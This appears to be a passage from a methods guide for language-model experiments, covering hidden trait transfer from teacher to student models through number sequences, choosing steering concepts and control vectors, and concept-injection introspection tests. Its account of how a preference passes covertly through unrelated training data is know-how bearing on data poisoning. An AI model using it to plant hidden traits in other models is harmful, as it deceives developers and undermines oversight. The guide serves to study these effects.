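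The teacher's trait came first in 222 of the 900 cases. With 30 possible answers, a trait that had no special influence would come first in only about 30 of them, so these figures don't mean that transfer usually fails. The data clearly carried information about the trait, but often not enough to separate it from the 29 alternatives. Zhao and Zhong trained most students only once and used the same traits across conditions, so the 900 cases are not independent, and the exact percentage could change with new training runs.

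#### Separating related traits from general shifts

Some competitors gain probability because training on numbers shifts the model's color preferences in general. Before training, "blue" had 88.5% of the total probability that Qwen gave to the 30 colors. Early in training, its log-probability fell in students from 29 of the 30 teachers, while those of most other colors rose. The matrix compares each student with the untreated model, so its entries include this shift. Comparing each student with a control student trained on ordinary numbers would remove much of it.

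With a full matrix, researchers can also subtract each answer's average gain across all teachers. Suppose that "green" gains 2.4 nats on average and "emerald" gains 0.2. In the invented example, the emerald teacher then raised "green" by only 0.25 nats more than the average teacher did, but "emerald" by 0.84 nats more. The emerald data would therefore have a specific effect on "emerald", even though "green" has the larger raw gain.

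Zhao and Zhong subtracted the averages for both answers and teachers, then added back the overall average. In all 30 conditions, transfer was still stronger between related traits, meaning different members of the same group, than between traits from different groups. The difference ranged from 0.031 to 5.840 nats, so it was tiny in some conditions.

The timing of the measurement also matters. In the experiment with a vermilion teacher, "vermilion", "red", "scarlet" and "crimson" had gained similar amounts after 50 training steps. By the end, "red" had gained 10.89 nats over the control student and "scarlet" 6.21, but "vermilion" only 0.16. Stopping early would have suggested a general preference for reds, and measuring only "vermilion" at the end would have shown almost no effect.

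The answer that gains the most isn't always the most likely one. In the final vermilion student, "scarlet" had 82.9% of the probability among the 30 colors and "red" had 17.0%, although "red" had gained more. Experimenters should therefore report final probabilities as well as gains.

The scale may also help explain why Tang and colleagues found much more specific transfer. They measured ten animals in percentage points, which make large relative gains by rare animals look negligible. No animal other than the target rose by more than 1.7 points in any of their same-model tests. Scale is probably not the only reason, because the two studies also used different models and created their teachers differently.

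#### Comparison concepts near and far

An experimenter usually can't train a student for every trait in a large matrix, but can measure many answers from each student with little extra work. The comparison concepts should include some near the target, such as the fox and dog for a wolf teacher, and some far from it, such as the dolphin and eagle. If even the far ones become more common answers, training may have made the student more likely to name unusual animals in general.

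Everyday groupings are a reasonable first guess about which concepts are near, but the steering test that predicts transfer can give a better one. Zhao and Zhong added each teacher's vector to the untreated model and measured how much every answer gained. In Qwen2.5-7B, these gains correlated with the transfer matrix from ordinary training on numbers at 0.80 for colors and 0.48 for animals. The test requires no student training, so it can identify likely competitors before the main experiment. With a correlation of 0.48, though, it may miss some, so it would be unwise to measure only the competitors it picks out.

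Another model's matrix is a poor substitute for one measured on the model being studied. For animals, average transfers between groups had a median correlation of 0.46 between pairs of models, but individual transfers had a correlation of only 0.13. It may be safe to assume that big cats will affect one another in a new model, but not that lions will affect tigers more than they affect leopards.

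In the color results, both crimson and vermilion teachers raised "red" more than their own colors, perhaps because "red" is the ordinary name for both shades. A preference for beagles might similarly emerge as a preference for dogs. If the experiment needs a specific transfer, the target should be a name at the level of specificity people normally use, and the comparisons should include the broader category.

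### Distractor animals in multiple-choice tests

An experimenter can list the target animal among other animals, called distractors, as answer options instead of asking an open question. Magistrali and colleagues used this method to test whether a trait can transfer through choices alone. A neutral student model wrote five number lists for each prompt. A second copy of the model, the judge, calculated how much more likely each list became when a system prompt told the judge to love the target animal. The student then trained on the judge's preferences.

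The final test asked the student to choose between a phoenix, cat, penguin, panda and lion. The cat, lion and panda were the targets in different versions of the experiment, so each also served as a comparison for the other two. Magistrali and colleagues added the phoenix and penguin to reduce spurious signals and make the test harder. Having more options also leaves more room for the student's rate of choosing the target to increase.

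This format also helps with floor effects, because it replaces hundreds of possible answers with five. An animal that the model almost never names spontaneously may have a measurable probability on a short list. The true baseline is the control student's rate rather than chance. In the experiment with six animal pictures, the control student chose the panda in 30.5% of trials, while random choice would have selected it in 16.7%.

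The list of options can also make a result misleading. Suppose an emerald student now prefers green, but the options are emerald, blue, yellow, black and white. The student may choose emerald because it is the closest option to green, and the experimenter would mistake a broad shift for a specific one. The distractors should therefore include the most likely competitor, which here is green. An open question is a useful second test because it allows answers that nobody thought to list.

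Distractors don't remove the differences between targets. Magistrali and colleagues trained one student towards the judge's choices and another against them, then counted how often the first gave the target a higher probability. With direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, this happened on 82% of questions for the cat, 96% for the lion and 52% for the panda. They suggest that the panda result may be due to the judge's weaker initial preference for pandas. But when the students trained directly on the preferred or rejected lists, the figure was 84% for the panda and 70% for the cat. The order changed with the training method, so baseline preference is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

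With pictures, a model may also choose the target more often because it has become better or worse at recognizing the animals. The vision-language experiments included a separate test of recognition, with questions such as which picture showed the lion. They also used a stricter control than the standard design does. The control teacher trained on the same pairs of pictures as the biased teacher, but the target was the labeled choice exactly half the time. Both teachers therefore saw the target equally often, so exposure alone could not explain a difference between their students.

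### A procedure for selecting targets

An experimenter should first decide whether the experiment is meant to show that transfer can happen or to estimate how often it does. Testing a new filter against transfer requires targets that transfer without the filter, so it makes sense to select animals that transfer well in a pilot. The same selection would inflate an estimate of how many animal preferences transfer. To make that estimate, the experimenter should draw targets from the whole range of baseline rates and report all of them, including those that fail the pilot.

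Next, the target needs a detectable baseline. This matters mainly for interpreting failures, since Trump's result shows that a name can transfer strongly from a rate near zero. At a baseline of 0.2%, a control student would name the target about ten times in 5,000 answers, enough to notice a large fall. At 0.01%, the name would probably not appear, so a fall would be undetectable. The baseline should also be low enough to leave room for a rise, and the model should be willing to answer the question with and without the trait prompt.

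A pilot can then proceed from the cheapest test to the most expensive:

1. Ask the teacher the preference questions. If it doesn't reliably name the target, the system prompt has failed, and there is no reason to generate training data.
2. Add the teacher's vector to the untreated model at several strengths, and measure the target and all the comparison concepts. Compare the results with the baseline, and check that the answers are still coherent.
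3. Train one student and its control for a few candidates, including at least one that responded strongly to steering. Measure them at several points in training, in case a trait appears late as the peacock did.

The third step takes less computing time than one might expect. Van der Weijden and colleagues report about 518 hours on consumer graphics cards for 1,094 combinations of model, task, trait and seed, an average of just under half an hour each. Because the runs are this short, relying on steering alone is hard to justify for models of this size.

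If a strongly steerable animal doesn't transfer even after longer training, the experimenter should suspect the model or the training settings before replacing the animal. Ministral showed almost no effect for animals, actors or politicians, so a longer list of candidates might not have helped. If some animals transfer and others don't, the final set should include several that do. The experimenter should fix their near and far comparisons before the main experiment and exclude the pilot students from its results.

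## Choosing concepts for steering experiments

Steering can serve as a low-effort pilot for trait transfer, but it is also an experiment in its own right. The researcher collects text that shows the concept and text that lacks it, and these two collections determine what the steering vector contains. A badly chosen concept can therefore spoil both the steering and the measurement of its effect.

### Building a vector from contrasting examples

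The standard method is a difference of means at one layer, between positive examples, which show the concept, and negative examples, which lack it:

*v* = average *h* of the positive examples − average *h* of the negative examples

Here *h* is the activation vector for one example. During generation, the researcher adds a multiple of *v* at the chosen layer:

steered activation = original activation + *α* × *v*

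The number *α* sets the strength, and a negative *α* pushes the model away from the concept. If the examples come in pairs, such as one question with two opposite answers, subtracting within each pair and then averaging gives the same vector.

In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used 50 examples of each kind per concept. As an alternative, they trained a linear classifier to tell the two kinds apart and used its weights as the vector. In two of their three models, the classifier's vectors needed strengths about 20 times larger, so a suitable strength for one method can't be inferred from the other.

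The subtraction removes whatever the two collections share and keeps every consistent difference between them. If the positive examples are stories about wolves in dark forests and the negative examples are recipes, the resulting vector will represent forests, darkness and storytelling as well as wolves. Replacing the recipes with stories about dogs in the same forests would remove most of these extra concepts, but it would also remove everything that wolves and dogs have in common. Steering with this new vector pushes the model away from dogs, which directly reduces "dog" answers, so dogs can no longer serve as an independent comparison concept. Neutral negative examples are better for testing whether a model brings up wolves at all, and dog stories are better for testing whether it prefers wolves to dogs.

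The examples should also vary in how they express the concept. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, built each vector from about three to eight sentences in Chinese and English, subtracting a baseline built from ten neutral sentences. Some sentences named the concept, and others only described it, such as "the city where the Eiffel Tower stands" for Paris. A vector built this way is less likely to represent only a word's spelling.

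If a concept is hard to steer, rewording the contrast is unlikely to help. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) compared seven prompt types on 36 datasets about a model's behavior and personality. For the same behavior, vectors from different prompt types pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well, and behaviors that responded poorly to one prompt type tended to respond poorly to the others. An earlier paper, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun et al., 2025), found that steering moved 29% to 43% of test samples in the wrong direction, depending on the prompt type, and around half for the six least steerable datasets. Experimenters should report this share alongside the average effect, which hides it.

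### A test before steering

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes a test that requires no steering. It uses the logit lens, which takes the activations from an intermediate layer and applies the model's final step, the one that turns activations into a score for every token. The measure, called *A*lin, is the model's accuracy when it answers from that layer:

*A*lin = prompts for which the correct answer gets the highest score ÷ all prompts

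For the prompt "Paris is the capital of", the layer succeeds if "France" scores higher than every other token in Gemma-2-2B's vocabulary of about 256,000. Billa calculated *A*lin at every layer and compared the highest value with the largest increase that steering produced in the probability of a target answer.

Across mixed families of concepts, such as arithmetic, geography and analogies, the correlation was only 0.18, which Billa could not distinguish from zero. These families differed in their prompt formats, in how many answers were possible and in how many prompts had the target answer. The arithmetic vector rested on 74 prompts with the answer "9", but the analogy vector on only three with the answer "dark". Billa then wrote 25 controlled families. Each has two possible answers, both single tokens, with about 22 items per answer and consistent templates, which gives roughly 88 prompts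 per answer. Across the 24 families that could be steered, the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models. These are some of the results for Gemma-2-2B:

| Family | Possible answers | Highest *A*lin | Largest gain from steering (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | Europe / Asia | 0.41 | 19.8 |
| Material | metal / wood | 0.38 | 16.7 |
| Phase | solid / liquid | 0.21 | 14.6 |
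| Type of animal | mammal / bird | 0.42 | 13.2 |
| Living thing | plant / animal | 0.49 | 3.8 |
| Temperature | hot / cold | 0.11 | 2.4 |
| Parity | even / odd | 0.27 | 0.6 |
| Danger | dangerous / safe | 0.00 | 0.1 |

Something besides better control probably also raised the correlation. When Billa added three of the original families back to the 24 controlled ones, the correlation for Gemma stayed at 0.86. The controlled set is also larger and includes many concepts, like danger, with almost no *A*lin and almost no response to steering, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain. Among families with an *A*lin above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B, but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models. The test is therefore good at ruling out concepts that are unlikely to respond to steering, but in some models it is less reliable for ranking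 the promising ones.

Parity shows why a second check is useful. Its *A*lin is moderate, but when Billa applied the model's final step to the steering vector, "odd" ranked below more than 13,000 other tokens. The vector separated even numbers from odd ones without pointing towards the word "odd". Gender is a more doubtful exception. Billa attributes its weak response to a baseline of about 40% for "she", which left little room for improvement, but that still leaves 60 percentage points. Billa also reports two different gains, 1.2 points in the discussion and 15.1 in the full list of families.

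Researchers can find the best layer the same way. At Gemma's middle layer, where many steer by default, *A*lin was zero for all five original families and steering had almost no effect. A trained classifier told the target examples from the others with over 93% accuracy at every layer, including early ones where steering did nothing. A model can therefore contain the information needed to recognize a concept in a form that steering cannot use.

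Unlike baseline rates, these results carry over fairly well between models. *A*lin in a model with 1.5 billion parameters predicted steering in Llama-3.1-8B with a correlation of 0.85, so an experimenter could screen a long list of candidates on a small model. However, the test needs prompts with one correct, single-token answer. These would be easy to write for "wolf", such as "The wild ancestor of the dog is the", but harder for a trait such as politeness.

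### Does separation predict success?

Two studies differ on whether steering works better when the positive and negative examples are further apart. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B and found no relationship, with a correlation of −0.045. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, used 38 datasets and found correlations of 0.69 to 0.82 in six models.

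The two studies measured different things. Bhattarai and Alhanai compared the separation with the spread inside each group:

signal-to-noise ratio = (length of *v*)² ÷ (total variance of positive activations + total variance of negative activations)

Two concepts can have vectors of the same length but very different ratios of length to spread, if the examples of one agree closely and those of the other are scattered. Bas and Novak did not divide by the spread, and they describe their measure as a difference in activations in one passage but as a difference in trait scores in another. Their outcome was the average trait score under steering, so a behavior that the model already showed could score well even if steering did not increase it. Bhattarai and Alhanai measured how steeply the preference for the target answer rose with steering strength, which largely removes the influence of the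 starting level.

Braun's results support the version that takes spread into account. Steering was more reliable when the differences within individual pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the positive and negative examples overlapped less along the vector. Bhattarai and Alhanai offer an explanation based on artificial data in which they knew the concept's true direction. The signal-to-noise ratio correlated at 0.91 with how closely the calculated vector matched that direction. A low ratio may therefore mean that the examples don't isolate the concept, in which case better examples could help.

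These positive results come from multiple-choice questions, whereas Bas and Novak scored free text, so the ratio may be less useful for predicting what a model writes. But calculating it takes almost no compute once the vector exists, and a candidate with a low ratio is worth examining further.

### Rarity and abstraction

Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, found no sign that rarity makes a concept easier or harder to steer. This is relevant to experimenters who may choose rare concepts because they want few prior associations, though the paper used a different kind of steering. Its model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is a mixture of experts. Each layer contains 128 small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to eight of them. For each concept, the researchers found the experts that most often process its words and raised the router's scores for those experts,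 without adding a vector to the activations.

Religion responded most strongly of the nine concepts. Its words became about 20 times as likely as when Athmaram and colleagues promoted random experts. Money words became 6.3 times as likely and law words 2.4 times, while medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion and time did not respond reliably. Word frequency had a correlation of only 0.11 with these effects, as did a measure of how distinctive each concept's words are, but with nine concepts the true correlation could be anywhere from roughly −0.6 to 0.7. The stronger evidence against rarity as an explanation is that religion had a higher baseline probability than most of the other concepts.

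Studies of abstraction seem to contradict one another. Fan and colleagues steered three small models towards 150 concepts and counted an attempt as successful if the answer showed the concept and still addressed the prompt coherently. They excluded prompt-concept pairs where the unsteered model already showed the concept, which prevents high baselines from being counted as successful steering. Success rates were lowest for surface features, such as emojis or capital letters, at 7% to 15% depending on the model and method. They were 13% to 30% for conversational behaviors, such as asking a clarifying question, and 13% to 27% for personas, topics and overall style.

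Wu and colleagues found the reverse for the subject of a text. They steered Qwen3-8B and measured the change in the log-probability of the target's words compared with those of a paired concept. The average effect was 20.4 for objects, 17.4 for people and 14.6 for cities, but only 8.2 for animals and 7.5 for abstract ideas. Bas and Novak reported that steering was worst for public figures, with an average trait score of 51.4 out of 100, compared with 89.1 when they prompted the model to play the person. Personality traits scored 90.8 under steering and 87.9 under prompting.

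Much of the disagreement comes from the outcome measure. A vector for Einstein can make words about Einstein more likely without enabling the model to write a convincing impersonation. "Concrete" can also describe either a thing, such as a piano, or a rule, such as capitalization, and there is no reason to expect a model to represent the two similarly. Even within one study, the ranking can depend on the comparison. When Bas and Novak varied the steering strength, personas and formatting reached higher peaks than personality traits, the reverse of the ranking they found when comparing steering with prompting. These results don't support a general preference for concrete or abstract concepts, so it is safer to choose all the targets in an experiment from one category.

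All three groups agree that as steering strength increases, the concept appears more often up to a point, then less often or in incoherent text. That point differs between concepts, so using a single strength for every concept would favor some of them.

Whether a concept seems steerable can depend on which outcome is measured. In another experiment by Athmaram and colleagues, money words became 3.6 times as likely as with random experts, but they made up only about 1% of the generated text. An experimenter who wants to change what a model writes should pilot the concept on written answers as well as on probabilities.

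### Matched pairs and an apparent effect of model size

Wu and colleagues audited steering in 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They used 24 concepts in 12 matched pairs, including Paris and Tokyo, Einstein and Shakespeare, Eagle and Dolphin, and Freedom and Justice. Each concept acts as the control for its partner. The vector for Paris passes only if it meets three conditions:

1. It makes words about Paris more likely relative to words about Tokyo.
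2. The vector for Tokyo has the opposite effect.
3. Random vectors do not have the effect.

The second condition is especially hard to meet. If any city vector made "Paris" more likely, perhaps because Paris is the model's default guess for a city, testing the Tokyo vector would reveal this.

The pairs are not equally well matched, however. Eagle is paired with Dolphin, another animal, but Piano is paired with Dinosaur. A piano and a dinosaur are easier to separate than freedom and justice, so the large effect for objects and the small one for abstract ideas may partly reflect how different the paired concepts are. Experimenters should measure the similarity within each pair before comparing categories.

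The audit also shows how a trend can arise from measurement choices. With a common set of choices, steering seemed to grow steadily stronger from the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to the 14-billion-parameter one. Wu and colleagues identify three problems with these choices:

- **Raw units.** They added the same multiple of each model's raw vector. The vector's length ranged from 12% to 27% of the length of the activations, with no regular relationship to model size, so some models received a much stronger push than others.
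- **The first token.** They measured only the probability of the target's first token and did not compare it with the paired concept.
- **A fixed layer and strength.** They steered every model two-thirds of the way through its layers, but all of the Qwen3 models responded best at about four-fifths.

To make the pushes comparable, they set the vector's length to a fixed fraction *c* of the activation's length:

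steered activation = *h* + *c* × (length of *h*) × *v* ÷ (length of *v*)

They then chose the layer and strength using three-quarters of the concepts and tested those settings on the remaining quarter, rotating until they had tested every concept. In order of model size, 71%, 100%, 79%, 79% and 75% of the concepts passed. With a fixed layer and strength, 50%, 88%, 25%, 50% and 25% had passed, which might have suggested that steering fails in larger models.

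Wu and colleagues conclude that correcting any one of the three problems removes the trend, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence for the problems themselves. The experiment that varied the units and the layer used the corrected outcome throughout, so it didn't test either of the other corrections alone. With all three problems corrected, the effect still rose by 0.31 for each doubling of model size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.73. A trend therefore remains possible but unproven, and Wu and colleagues estimate that settling the question would take three to four times as many concepts or models.

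Raw units cause the same problem when an experimenter compares concepts within one model. Billa added vectors at their natural lengths. In Gemma, the length was 132.8 for metal and wood, 13.9 for even and odd, and 2.4 for natural and artificial. Some concepts that seemed impossible to steer may just have had much shorter vectors. Scaling all vectors to the same length makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't improve a poor vector. A very short vector may be mostly noise, which rescaling amplifies.

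### What each control vector rules out

Even with a good concept, a change in behavior doesn't show that the concept caused it. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, compared steering vectors with three kinds of control vector in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on seven behaviors including flattery, refusal and hallucination. Raj chose the layers and strengths on one set of questions and fixed them before testing on another, which left 109 combinations of model, behavior, layer and strength. Raj generated 20 control vectors of each kind for every combination.

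**Random vectors** of the same length as the real vector rule out the possibility that any vector that long would produce the change. They are the easiest control to pass, because a random vector usually disturbs a model much less than a meaningful one of equal length.

**Shuffled labels** test the procedure for building the vector. Raj kept the same pairs of examples but swapped the positive and negative labels in each pair with probability one half, then averaged as usual and rescaled the result to the real vector's length. If these vectors worked as well as the real one, the effect would come from the example texts or the calculation rather than from the difference between positive and negative examples.

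**Vectors matched on disruption** deal with the weakness of random vectors. Steering might damage the model's output in general, and the damage might happen to favor one answer. Raj measured how much the real vector changed the next-token probabilities on 48 prompts about the other six behaviors, using a quantity called KL divergence:

KL divergence = sum over all tokens of *p*(before) × log [*p*(before) ÷ *p*(after)]

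Raj then adjusted the strength of each random vector until it caused the same disruption, to within 10%. This worked for 94.7% of the attempted controls, but only 82% in Mistral.

The real vectors moved the probability of the chosen answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points in the intended direction, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.5 to 14.4. The controls had almost no average effect in any model:

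| Average gain in percentage points | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real vector | 16.8 | 8.8 | 16.3 | 8.1 |
| Random, equal length | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | −1.1 |
| Matched on disruption | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Individual controls were less reassuring than the averages. The real vector exceeded the 97.5th percentile of its 20 controls in 105 of the 109 combinations when the controls were random vectors, in 92 when they were vectors matched on disruption, and in only 79 when they came from shuffled labels. The shuffling method probably explains the difference. If the pairs agree closely, any imbalance in the random swaps leaves a small remnant of the original vector, or of its opposite, and rescaling restores that remnant to full length. Some shuffled vectors may then steer almost as well as the real one, while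 others steer equally strongly in the opposite direction, so their effects cancel out in the average. Experimenters using this control should report how similar each shuffled vector is to the real one, and preferably reject swaps that are far from balanced.

Steering with **another concept's vector** tests whether any meaningful vector of a similar kind would have the same effect, a possibility that none of Raj's three controls can rule out. If a fox vector makes a model name wolves as often as a wolf vector does, the experiment has produced a preference for wild canines. Athmaram and colleagues promoted each concept's experts in turn and measured the effect on every concept's words. Promoting nature made religion words more likely and nature words less likely, and promoting law raised religion words about as much as law words. Only religion and money, the two strongest concepts, clearly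 raised their own words most.

The similarity of two concepts' vectors poorly predicts how much steering with one will affect the other. Raj tested all 42 ordered pairs of behaviors at seven depths in four models, steering with the same relative strength each time. The cosine similarity between vectors had a correlation of 0.29 with the effect on the other behavior, and it did not predict the absolute size of that effect. The experimenter therefore has to steer with the other concept's vector and measure the result, ideally for both near and distant concepts.

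### Separating the concept from its answer label

Many steering experiments use multiple-choice questions, which create an association unrelated to the concept's history. If "wolf" is always option A in the examples, the vector may partly represent the letter A. None of Raj's three control vectors would reveal this, because they don't represent the letter.

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, tested for this with judgments about social norms. Their questions ask whether a behavior in a particular setting, such as an engineer or a chef cooking food on a boat, is taboo, normal or expected. They built vectors from questions in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected, then kept the vectors fixed and changed only how the answers appeared. In one version, they reversed the letters, so that A meant expected and C meant taboo. In another, the model answered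 with the label words. In a third, it answered with the codewords "dax" for taboo, "blicket" for normal and "wug" for expected.

| Form of the answers | Standardized effect towards the intended label |
|---|---|
| Original letters | 4.94 |
| Reversed letters | 0.00 |
| Label words | 5.49 |
| Opaque codewords | 4.71 |

The standardized effect is the average change beyond that of equal-length random vectors, divided by its standard deviation across test items. The zero for reversed letters is an average of movements in both directions. The vectors still promoted the originally correct letters, which roughly canceled their effect on the intended meaning. The large effects for label words and codewords show that the vectors also represented that meaning. Testing only the original letters would have hidden the vectors' effect on the letters themselves, while testing only the reversed letters might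 have led an experimenter to conclude that steering had failed.

Whether the letter or the meaning has more effect depends on the model and the task. Across a larger set of conditions, the letter's position in its series mattered more than the meaning in Llama, Mistral and Gemma, but less in Qwen. On another dataset, about whether actions are good or bad, meaning had the larger effect overall. Each new combination of model and task therefore needs its own check.

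Codewords are useful only if the model can follow the key. Gao and colleagues asked the four unsteered models what each codeword meant, and all four decoded every one correctly. Two older Llama 2 models scored only 71% and 75% on a similar test, so Gao and colleagues did not rely on those models' codeword results. Codewords also need to be tested for prior associations. "Wug", "blicket" and "dax" are standard nonsense words in research on how children learn language, and a model has probably read about them many times. Swapping the codewords between labels would keep any such association from favoring one answer.

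Researchers can reduce the problem when building the vector. Gao and colleagues made a separate vector for each of the six ways to assign three letters to three labels, averaged the six, and restored the original length. The letters' advantage over meaning shrank in all four models, though a small advantage remained in Mistral. They also tried recording the activations before the answer options appeared, which nearly eliminated the effect of the letters but also made the effect on meaning very small. For a wolf vector, the better solution is to put "wolf" behind each letter equally often in the examples, then test the vector on questions that the model answers with the animal's name.

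## Choosing concepts a model must detect and name

In concept injection experiments, unlike in ordinary steering, the model must say whether it detects a concept and name it. Prior associations can distort either answer. Models answer "yes" far more readily for some concepts than for others, and a model that can't tell which concept it received gives its default guess.

### Lindsey's design

Lindsey ran the original experiment on Claude models in 2025. The procedure was the same for every word:

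1. Lindsey drew 50 words at random, including "bread", "secrecy" and "xylophones".
2. Lindsey built each word's steering vector from the request "Tell me about" that word, subtracting the average for other random words.
3. The prompt told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind, and would do so on some trials but not on others. It then asked whether the model detected one and, if so, what it was about.
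4. The injection began just before this question and continued throughout the answer.
5. Another model judged whether the answer was coherent, claimed a detection and named the right concept, in that order.

Trials without an injection show how often a model claims to detect something that isn't there. The Claude models then on public release made no such claims in 100 trials. To test for a bias towards "yes", Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Claude Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer is "no", and "yes" answers did not become more common. In a third control, the prompt let the model talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so it could mention the injected concept without claiming a detection. Opus 4.1 still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials, close to its usual 20%. These rates come from 2025 models and are a poor guide to what current models can do.

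The second control works only if its questions can reveal a bias towards answering "yes". Simple factual questions barely revealed this bias in Qwen3-235B, so Lederman and Mahowald wrote questions that imitated the injection prompt but made absurd claims. At one of the settings where the model seemed best at detecting injections, it reported feeling that it had hands in 29% of trials, and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect injected thoughts more often than it agreed with either absurd claim, so the bias doesn't fully explain its reports of injection. Small models can fail even simple questions. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) describes a general shift towards "yes" in Llama-3.1-8B, which affected questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater.

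### "Apple" as a default guess

Lederman and Mahowald repeated Lindsey's experiment with Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, two of the largest open models. They added 771 common nouns, chosen to cover a wide range of concreteness and frequency, to the original 50 words and injected all 821 at many layers and strengths. Neither model reported an injection in the trials without one. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected between 3.6% and 53.9% of injections but named the right concept in 1.3% to 13.9% of trials. Llama's highest rates were 31.7% for detection and 12.9% for naming.

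When Qwen named a specific wrong concept, it usually answered "apple" (3,542 of 4,733 times, or 74.8%). "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. "Dog" was the second most common in Qwen and the third in Llama, at 5% to 6%. For comparison, "apple" makes up about 0.003% of the words in a large collection of film and television subtitles.

Lederman and Mahowald also compared the wrong answers with the injected concepts, using human norms for concreteness (on a scale of 1 to 5) and pleasantness (1 to 9). Even with "apple" excluded, Qwen's wrong guesses were more concrete, averaging 4.06 against 3.70, and more pleasant, averaging 6.59 against 5.79. Llama's wrong guesses were also more concrete and more positive than the injected concepts, and they were more common words.

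"Apple" was not among the 821 concepts, so it could never be an exact match. If it had been included, it would probably have looked like the concept that Qwen identified best. Leaving it out only partly removes the problem, because the grading instructions allowed any answer in the same semantic neighborhood as the injected concept. A grader could therefore have marked "apple" correct for "fruit", "banana" and "lemon", which were all on the list.

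An experimenter might hope to find a model's default guess by asking it for a word. The answer depends heavily on the wording of the request, as these probabilities for the two models without any injection show:

| Request | "Apple" in Qwen | Qwen's likeliest answer | "Apple" in Llama | Llama's likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a word. | 96.9% | Apple | 0.01% | Cloud |
| Name a noun, any noun. | 35.2% | Apple | under 0.01% | Mountain |
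| Say a word. | 21.3% | Hello | 0.01% | Cloud |
| Pick a random word. | 2.4% | But | under 0.01% | The |
| Name the first word that comes to mind. | 2.1% | Sun | 0.5% | Space |

The last request alone would not have revealed Qwen's default, "apple", and none of the five would have revealed Llama's. Without an injection, Qwen gave "apple" a probability of at most 0.014% at any layer, even on the injection prompt. The default seems to emerge only after something disturbs the model, and Lederman and Mahowald leave the reason open. Under injection, it also affected answers to other questions. Qwen claimed a special interest in fruits in 22.7% of trials, although the injected concepts were words such as "editor", "winner" and "situation".

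Other models show a similar tendency. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) numbered their trials from 1 to 10 because some higher numbers caused false reports. Calling a question "Trial 30" reliably made Gemma-3-27B report a thought about apples. One unreleased version of Claude Opus 4 often claimed to detect thoughts without an injection, and it named "apple" and "elephant" most. "Apple" is therefore a poor probe concept for any injection experiment, and each model may have other defaults.

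### How much detection varies between concepts

Macar and colleagues injected 500 concepts into Gemma-3-27B, each 100 times at the same layer and strength. The model detected the injection in 38.2% of trials on average, but few concepts had rates near that average. It detected 55 concepts at least 90% of the time and never detected 63. The detection rate was 100% for garlic, 99% for chocolate and 97% for trees, but zero for silk, mirrors, pillows, irony and karma.

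The result of a study that used only ten of these words would depend heavily on which ten it used. It could have found that Gemma nearly always notices an injection if all ten came from the top group, which includes garlic, chocolate and trees, or that Gemma can't do the task at all if they came from the bottom group. Drawing the words at random avoids these extremes but still leaves a wide margin of error. If the standard deviation between words is about 33 percentage points, which is consistent with the published figures, the average for ten random words would fall between about 18% and 58% in 95% of draws. Running more trials on the same ten words wouldn't narrow that range, because the uncertainty comes from the choice of words.

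Comparisons between kinds of concept would be even less reliable. An experimenter who used garlic, chocolate and trees as the concrete concepts, and irony, karma and skepticism as the abstract ones, would find a very large advantage for concrete concepts. If silk, mirrors and pillows replaced the first three, the advantage would disappear. Macar and colleagues describe the most easily detected concepts as concrete, distinctive and rich in sensory detail, whereas Lindsey found that Claude Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns. The models may differ, but the results could also differ because the two studies used different words.

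Nobody has found a simple property that predicts which concepts a model will detect. Macar and colleagues ruled out the length of the vector and how directly it promotes particular output words. A regression on the full vectors explained 44% of the variation between concepts. The ranking of concepts was stable, with an average correlation of 0.88 between sets of trials that differed only in trial number. An experimenter can therefore measure detection rates in a pilot and expect them to hold for the same model, prompt and settings.

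How experimenters use the pilot affects what their results mean. In their task of locating an injection among ten positions, Zou and colleagues kept the 300 concepts with the highest accuracy in a preliminary test. This is sensible for studying how detection works, since experimenters learn little about the mechanism from a concept the model never locates. But the resulting accuracy applies only to concepts that are easy to locate. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, a study of models that process both images and text, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) guarded against a related problem by using 50 concepts to choose the layer and strength, then testing those settings on 100 others. Gemma-3-27B detected and named 38% of the first group and 33% of the second, so reporting only the first figure would have modestly overstated its ability.

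### Correcting for guessing

A correct name is weak evidence if the model would often have given that name anyway. The correction compares two rates for each concept *c*:

*H*(*c*) = how often the model names *c* when the experimenter injects *c*

*F*(*c*) = how often the model names *c* when the experimenter injects something else

corrected rate = *H*(*c*) − *F*(*c*)

The second rate has to come from trials with other injections. Without an injection, most models report detecting nothing and name no concept, so *F* would be close to zero even for "apple". *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) compared injected trials with uninjected ones. The experimenters supplied the beginning of the answer, up to "The thought is about the word", and ranked all possible next tokens. After an injection of "lightning", that word ranked first in both models tested. Without the injection,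 it ranked 18,967th in one and 25,338th in the other. This shows that the models don't say "lightning" when undisturbed, but they might still say it after any disturbance.

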